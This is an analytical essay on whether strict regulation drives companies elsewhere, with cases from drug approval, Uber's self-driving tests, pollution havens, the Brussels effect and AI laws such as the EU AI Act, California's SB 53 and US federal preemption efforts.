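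Faster approval can also harm patients. FDA's delay in approving thalidomide allowed time for evidence of harm to arrive from Germany. When American patients are the first to take a drug, FDA cannot learn from side effects elsewhere. Olson cites evidence that drugs with a shorter gap between foreign and American launches caused more adverse reactions after FDA approval.

### Uber's cars go to Arizona

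In December 2016 Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without the testing permit that Google, Ford and General Motors had obtained. It argued that its cars were more like Teslas running Autopilot, which needed none. After a week of argument, California revoked the registrations of 16 cars (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). The next day Uber trucked its cars to Arizona.

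Arizona had no special rules for self-driving cars, and Governor Doug Ducey welcomed Uber's "with open arms and wide open roads" (Automotive Fleet's *Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco*).

Uber did move its testing to avoid a law, and all four premises seem to fit except perhaps the last. But the law was not expensive to comply with, as the application fee was $150. Uber objected more to being treated as a self-driving company, which would have meant reporting its crashes and the times when a human had to take over. It also had a head start in Arizona, where it had worked on mapping with the University of Arizona since 2015 (CNNMoney, *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock*, 2016). In March 2017, less than three months after leaving, Uber got a California permit and resumed testing in San Francisco while continuing in Arizona.

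On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's Volvos struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road, had been looking at a phone.

Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days later. Uber closed its Arizona programme in May and laid off about 300 people there, so the jobs Arizona had gained lasted less than a year and a half. Other companies kept testing in the state, which still relied largely on companies to certify their own cars. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the factors contributing to the crash and recommended that the state examine each developer's safety plan before allowing tests.

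The evidence that California's permit would have saved Herzberg is weak. California required a trained operator and crash reports, but did not check whether the software could recognise a pedestrian. Uber had planned to put two people in the front of each car in San Francisco, and had cut the crew to one in Arizona before the crash. California's rules would also have allowed a crew of one.

Most of Uber's competitors stayed in California. About 20 companies held testing permits there when Uber left, and 66 held them four years later. Permit counts overstate the amount of testing, since some holders drove very little, and nobody can count the companies that never applied. But General Motors and Google's self-driving business were testing in both California and Arizona in 2016, so companies could use Arizona's looser rules without leaving California.

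California's stricter rules may have affected launches more than testing. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, but could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. Phoenix's wide, dry streets are also easier to drive on, so the law explains only part of that gap.

Lenient places can also become stricter. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires companies to get state authorisation before running commercial driverless services.

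### Factories and dirty air

Researchers have looked for regulatory flight most thoroughly in environmental law, where many rules depend on where a company operates. The pollution haven hypothesis is the idea that industry moves to places with weak pollution rules.

Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, compared US counties under the Clean Air Act, which imposes stricter rules where the air is dirtier. Between 1972 and 1987, the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. This figure overstates the national loss. If 100 jobs move from a strict county to a lenient one, the gap between them grows by 200 although no job has disappeared. Moving to another county is also easier than moving abroad, since the company keeps the same customers, currency and national law.

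The effects across countries are smaller. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's 2017 research review, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, found that countries that regulate ahead of others can lose some trade, jobs and factories in the short run, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These losses were small compared with the effects of transport costs, nearby customers and skilled workers. Stricter rules also encouraged companies to invent cleaner technology, but the gains usually didn't cover the cost of complying.

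Later work on Europe's carbon market, which makes factories pay for some of their emissions, supports the same conclusion. In *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022) tracked multinationals' emissions by region from 2007 to 2014 and found no sign that they had moved emissions out of Europe. But the carbon price was low for much of that time, and governments gave free permits to the industries most likely to leave. The result is therefore little evidence of what a high price without free permits would do.

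Lead batteries are a clear case of flight. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air, which mainly affected plants that recycle car batteries. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found that American exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply and Mexican recycling plants increased production. The air near the American plants became cleaner. The health of babies born within two miles of the Mexican plants worsened compared with that of babies born slightly further away.

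Recyclers could easily move their work to Mexico because trucks could carry the old batteries across the border. The American limit applied to air near American plants, so it did not limit pollution from recycling the same batteries in Mexico. Anyone judging whether such a law makes people safer has to include the Mexican families exposed to that pollution.

### When a strict rule spreads instead

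Companies sometimes respond to a strict law by following it everywhere. In *The Brussels Effect*, the law professor Anu Bradford (2020) explains how the European Union's rules spread this way without other countries adopting them. She gives five conditions for this to happen. The market must be large, its government must be able to enforce its rules, and those rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also govern something that cannot easily move, such as consumers. Finally, making different versions for different markets must cost the company more than making one that meets the strictest rules.

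Apple's responses to two EU rules show how much depends on that last condition. The EU required phones to use a common charging socket, USB-C, from the end of 2024. Apple adopted it in all its new iPhones worldwide in 2023, because making two designs would have been inconvenient. When the EU also required Apple to allow rival app stores, Apple at first allowed them only in the EU, because software can easily behave differently in different countries.

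Bradford's condition about consumers is the reverse of the flight argument's second premise. A company can move its factory out of Europe, but Europe's 450 million consumers stay there. The flight argument is therefore stronger for a small country, whose market a company can do without, and for rules on work that a company can do anywhere.

Spreading can fail for drugs too. A company can use the trials that satisfy the FDA to apply in Europe, so it may not have to pay for new trials in each market. But each regulator still makes its own decision, and the company can choose which one to apply to first.

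### Which demands give a reason to leave

The form of a law matters less than whether it applies to products sold in a place or to work done there.

| Form of demand | If it applies to products sold there | If it applies to work done there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety goal | No reason to leave | No reason to leave |
| Open standard | Little, though a company may withhold a product it fears a court would call unsafe | Some, if another place offers clearer rules |
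| Safety threshold | No reason to move a factory, but some to withhold a product that cannot pass cheaply | Strong for work that is cheap to move, such as battery recycling |
| Coverage threshold | A reason to keep sales below the number | A reason to keep the local operation small or split it up |
| Company-written rule | Little, because the company largely sets its own costs | Little, for the same reason |
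| Premarket approval | A reason to launch elsewhere first, which grows with the wait | A reason to test elsewhere, as Uber did |

The effect of a coverage threshold depends on the duties it triggers and on what it measures. A company can avoid a threshold based on local staff by moving some of them elsewhere, but that doesn't help if the threshold is based on worldwide sales.

Meat plants illustrate the row on company-written rules. Foreign plants that export meat to the United States must work under a system equivalent to the American one, so a company would gain little by moving a plant abroad to avoid writing a plan, even an expensive one.

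Premarket approval gives companies the strongest reason to launch elsewhere, but the government controls much of the delay. In London, for example, Waymo and Baidu are currently waiting for guidance from Transport for London. Both still plan to carry passengers there, since they can only serve that market by operating in the city. But in the meantime, a company with a limited number of cars will send them first to a city that is ready to allow passenger service.

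## Regulatory flight and AI law

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that the company might leave the European Union because of the AI Act, then a draft. Other companies and politicians have since warned that AI laws would drive developers away, and enough time has passed to compare some of these warnings with what the companies did.

### Altman's two-day threat

Sam Altman said in London on 24 May 2023 that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's draft AI rules, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He objected that the draft might class general models such as GPT-4 as "high risk", which would bring extra safety duties. Eight days earlier he had told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems.

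Two days later he tweeted that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", which the German broadcaster DW called a U-turn. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the act, said lawmakers would not give in to blackmail. The Decoder (2023), a site that covers AI, doubted that OpenAI had ever meant to leave a market of more than 500 million customers to Google.

The remark looks more like bargaining than a plan, and OpenAI later opened offices in several EU cities. Altman also told Reuters he had heard that the draft would be "pulled back". The final act set separate duties for general-purpose models instead of treating them as high risk by default. OpenAI had been lobbying for a similar approach since 2022, so the threat may have added little to that effort.

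### California after SB 53

In an August 2024 letter, Representative Zoe Lofgren warned of "a real risk" that California's SB 1047 would lead companies to incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). OpenAI (2024) quoted her the same month and added that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so these predictions were never tested. In his veto message, he wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (California Governor's Office, 2024).

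SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, provides a test of a much milder law. A year later the leading developers were still in California and growing quickly:

- Anthropic's staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026, according to Kaufman (2026), in *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk*. The company has taken nearly a million square feet in San Francisco's Financial District, including a 13-year lease on a building that it will move into during 2027.
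- OpenAI signed a major lease in Silicon Valley, where office vacancy fell to 14.1% in the second quarter of 2026, as Neely (2026) reported in *This time, San Francisco’s office boom is flowing south*.
- Tenants leased about 6.4 million square feet in San Francisco in the first half of 2026, with AI companies driving much of the demand, according to The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026).
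- AI companies accounted for 46% of the office space that American tech firms were looking for, and one San Francisco district had a quarter of it, as Dina (2026) found in *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand*.

Anthropic's staff figure covers the whole company, so not all of that growth was in California. The industry might also have grown faster without SB 53, although an effect large enough to matter should be visible in these figures. The lease is better evidence than the headcount, because a company that signs for 13 years expects to stay through several more rounds of state legislation. This evidence doesn't show what developers would have done under SB 1047, which included a duty of care and much larger fines.

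Much of the computing takes place outside California. xAI built its largest data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, and OpenAI's best-known site is in Abilene, Texas. Cheap land and quick access to electricity explain those choices better than safety law does, since companies were building outside the state before SB 53 existed. Elon Musk moved SpaceX's headquarters to Texas, but he blamed a California law about schools, and he publicly supported SB 1047.

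### Products that reached Europe late

In her letter, Lofgren cited Meta's decision not to release its most advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. She blamed Europe's "precautionary rules". Several other products have arrived there late.

| Product | Available elsewhere | Law the company blamed | Available in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | None publicly, though Ireland's privacy regulator had raised questions | July 2023 |
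| Meta's AI assistant | 2023 in the US | Data-protection law, after the Irish regulator objected to training on users' posts | March 2025, with fewer features |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | September 2024 | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment, mainly data-protection law | The licences for the 2024 and 2025 versions excluded developers based in the EU |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law | March 2025 |
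| Apple's live translation through AirPods | September 2025 | The Digital Markets Act | December 2025 |

None of these companies mainly blamed the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. The cases show that European privacy and competition laws can delay AI products, but nobody has yet shown that a safety duty kept a leading model out of Europe.

A company has reason to exaggerate a law's effect on its products, because blaming the law puts pressure on the officials who enforce it. Apple's claim that the Digital Markets Act delayed its AI features on iPhones in the EU is unusually easy to check. The act covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and Apple offered the same features on Macs in the EU in October 2024. The act therefore probably did delay them on iPhones. But Apple added French, German and other European languages only the following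 spring, so many customers would have had to wait anyway.

In June 2026, US export controls barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Customers in Paris therefore lost access, although no European regulator had objected to the models.

### What moving would achieve

The main AI laws apply largely according to where a company offers its models, but the argument that regulation will drive companies elsewhere is based on the idea that a law applies according to where a company works.

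The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A French start-up that moved to San Francisco would keep all its duties under the Act if it went on selling in France. The Act can also apply to a foreign company when people in the EU use its system's output. It mostly exempts research and testing before release.

New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in the state. The reach of California's SB 53 is less clear, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing used in training and doesn't mention a place. Californian courts generally presume that state laws don't govern conduct entirely outside the state, so the attorney general would probably need to show some connection to California, such as users or staff there.

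| Law | If the company moves its offices away but keeps its customers | If it also stops serving customers there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Nothing changes | Nearly all duties end |
| SB 53 | Probably little changes, except that its staff may lose the act's whistleblower protection | The duties probably end |
| RAISE Act | Nothing changes | The duties end |

PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports Scott Wiener's reply to OpenAI that leaving California over SB 1047 would make no sense, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state.

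To escape EU law, a company therefore has to give up its European customers. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it from Europe. Leaving would cost it €4 billion in sales a year. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be €600 million, so even paying it every year would cost much less than leaving. Leaving would be cheaper only for a company that made less than about 3% of its sales in Europe. The calculation leaves out compliance costs, which would have to be enormous to change the result, and the European Commission's power to order a model off the market, which would do no more damage than leaving voluntarily.

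Companies withhold single products from a market more often than they leave it, because withholding a product costs far less. If a new feature would bring in €50 million from Europe in its first six months and a rushed legal review would cost €60 million, the company will launch elsewhere first and do the review more slowly.

### Staying and resisting

Companies also resist laws without relocating. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act, but continued to operate in Europe. OpenAI signed the code. It then asked Governor Newsom to treat signatories as compliant with California's requirements, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. A company that has already paid to comply with a stricter rule has good reason to ask other governments to accept that compliance.

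In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. The European Commission refused, but that November it proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates for the duties on high-risk systems.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
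| --- | --- | --- |
| AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The act states high-risk duties in broad terms and relies on these standards for the details, so a company could have spent heavily to meet its own reading of the act, then had to start again when the standards came out. Some governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the duties. Supporters of the delay also argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. Campaign groups replied that the delay left people without protection from AI that was already affecting decisions about jobs and loans.

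The missing standards were a good reason to wait. The argument that Europe was falling behind is weaker, because the delay did not cover the duties on the most capable general-purpose models, where Europe is furthest behind. Sam Altman had objected to the high-risk category in 2023, but OpenAI's main products ended up largely outside it.

### Overriding the states

In the United States, companies have asked Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws. Preemption would free a company from California's SB 53 wherever it operates, without losing it any customers, while moving from San Francisco to Austin would probably free it from very little of the law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and leaders at OpenAI backed a political fund of about $100 million to fight AI regulation, according to The New Republic.

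| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | A similar ban in the annual defence bill | Failed |
| December 2025 | An executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened some of their broadband funding | In force, with no court ruling on a state's AI law |
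| June 2026 | A House draft, the Great American AI Act, with a three-year override | Superseded by a narrower bill |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws | Proposed |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with national rules for the largest developers | Pending, with changes planned |
| September 2026 | A Senate draft with a federal duty of care | Under negotiation |

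The executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI act, and their lawsuits may have influenced the legislators who rewrote it, even though it was unclear whether either would succeed.

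In its 2024 letter, OpenAI argued for federal law mostly on the grounds of expertise. It said that judging whether a model could help build a biological weapon takes specialists whom the federal government already employs, and that states would compete for the few others. Supporters of overriding state laws also argue that one state's view of acceptable risk may not represent the country's. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform rules on transparency, audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

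*For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) answers that a single state law cannot create a patchwork, that later states would find it easier to copy a good law than to write their own, and that Congress could still step in if they didn't copy it. CSIS finds that the state laws share the same core duties, so Salib was largely right about the copying. Overriding state laws without a federal law to replace them would have left no rules, so the 99–1 vote kept possible the only American laws aimed at catastrophic AI risk.

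The 2026 proposals differ in that most would replace state duties with federal ones. The June draft covered safety transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because its override of state law was so sweeping. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

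Federal law might also turn out stricter than state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in court. California, New York and Illinois have nothing comparable. The senators had not published a text by mid-September and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

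Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, went further in November by calling for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. Developers would have a common minimum standard but would still have to follow stricter state laws. Courts would have to decide which laws are more protective. If federal law required an audit every two years by government experts and Illinois required one every year by a private auditor, either could be considered stricter. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a floor more likely than the broad bans on state AI laws proposed in 2025.

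### Handing the lead to somebody else

The strongest worry about national limits is that foreign developers could take the lead even if no company moves abroad. If American law slows American developers, their Chinese competitors can carry on and catch up. CCIA (2024), a trade group for technology companies, warned that SB 1047 would let other countries dominate AI, and that those countries "may not play by the same rules". If the new leader is less careful, a law meant to reduce danger could increase it by giving that leader control of the most dangerous systems.

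The American lead in AI is small enough for regulatory delays to matter. Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A rule that delayed each American model by two months would reduce that lead to about five months. A limit that halved the speed of American research for a year would reduce it by six months, to about one. DeepSeek's success with little computing power suggests that a shortage of chips doesn't reliably keep competitors behind.

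People who doubt that regulation will drive AI developers abroad usually argue that large markets, advanced chips and skilled staff keep them in place. A lab that moved to China would lose many of its customers and legal access to the best American chips, and most of its engineers would probably refuse to go. This is a good answer to the fear that companies will leave, but not to the fear that regulation will help competitors already based abroad.

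Two other points reduce that fear. China regulates its own developers, and companies there must register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch, though officials have focused more on political content than on catastrophic risk. The American government can also directly affect the gap between the two countries by controlling chip exports. The New Republic argues that officials cannot consistently loosen those controls and also demand an end to state safety laws to beat China. Officials who favour chip sales reply that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

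The risk of regulatory flight is so far a weak objection to the AI laws in force. No developer has publicly shown that SB 53 delayed a model, and writing a framework that largely describes existing practice is unlikely to delay a lab by a month. The objection is much stronger against a strict limit on research, which could use up most of a seven-month lead within a year. Governments could avoid the problem by adopting the same limit, but each would need a way to check the other's data centres.

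### How the form of the law changes the incentive

A safety goal gives a developer no reason to move, since a lab in Tokyo that ignored Japan's AI act would gain nothing by moving to Seoul.

A coverage threshold rarely gives a developer a reason to relocate. SB 53's revenue test counts affiliates, so a large developer would still meet it after moving or setting up a separate subsidiary in Texas. A developer could keep a training run just under the compute threshold, but it could do that wherever it was based. At present this would save it little, because the duties above the threshold are cheap to meet.

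An open-ended legal standard can still apply to a company that moves out of the state. For example, a developer in Nevada could face a Californian court if its model helped somebody attack a hospital in Los Angeles. Contesting the wording of a law, as xAI did in Colorado, costs a company far less than giving up its customers in the state.

A hard cap would give a lab by far the strongest reason to move, because it would limit the work itself. Suppose that moving 1,000 researchers costs a lab $500 million. If SB 53 costs the lab $10 million a year, the move would take 50 years to pay for itself. If a state cap on self-improvement research cost it $2 billion a year in lost progress, the move would pay for itself in three months, provided that the cap did not also apply in the new location.

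The effect of the Californian cap proposed by Rob Bonta and Josh Becker would depend heavily on which labs and computing it covered. If it counted only computing inside California, a lab could avoid it without moving its staff, because an engineer in San Francisco can start an experiment in a Texan data centre. If it covered any lab that serves Californians, a lab could escape only by giving up those customers or persuading a court that a state may not control research carried out elsewhere. A federal cap would also apply in Texas, so a lab would have to go abroad to escape it, and it would need American permission to send its best chips to some of the most obvious destinations, such as the Gulf states.
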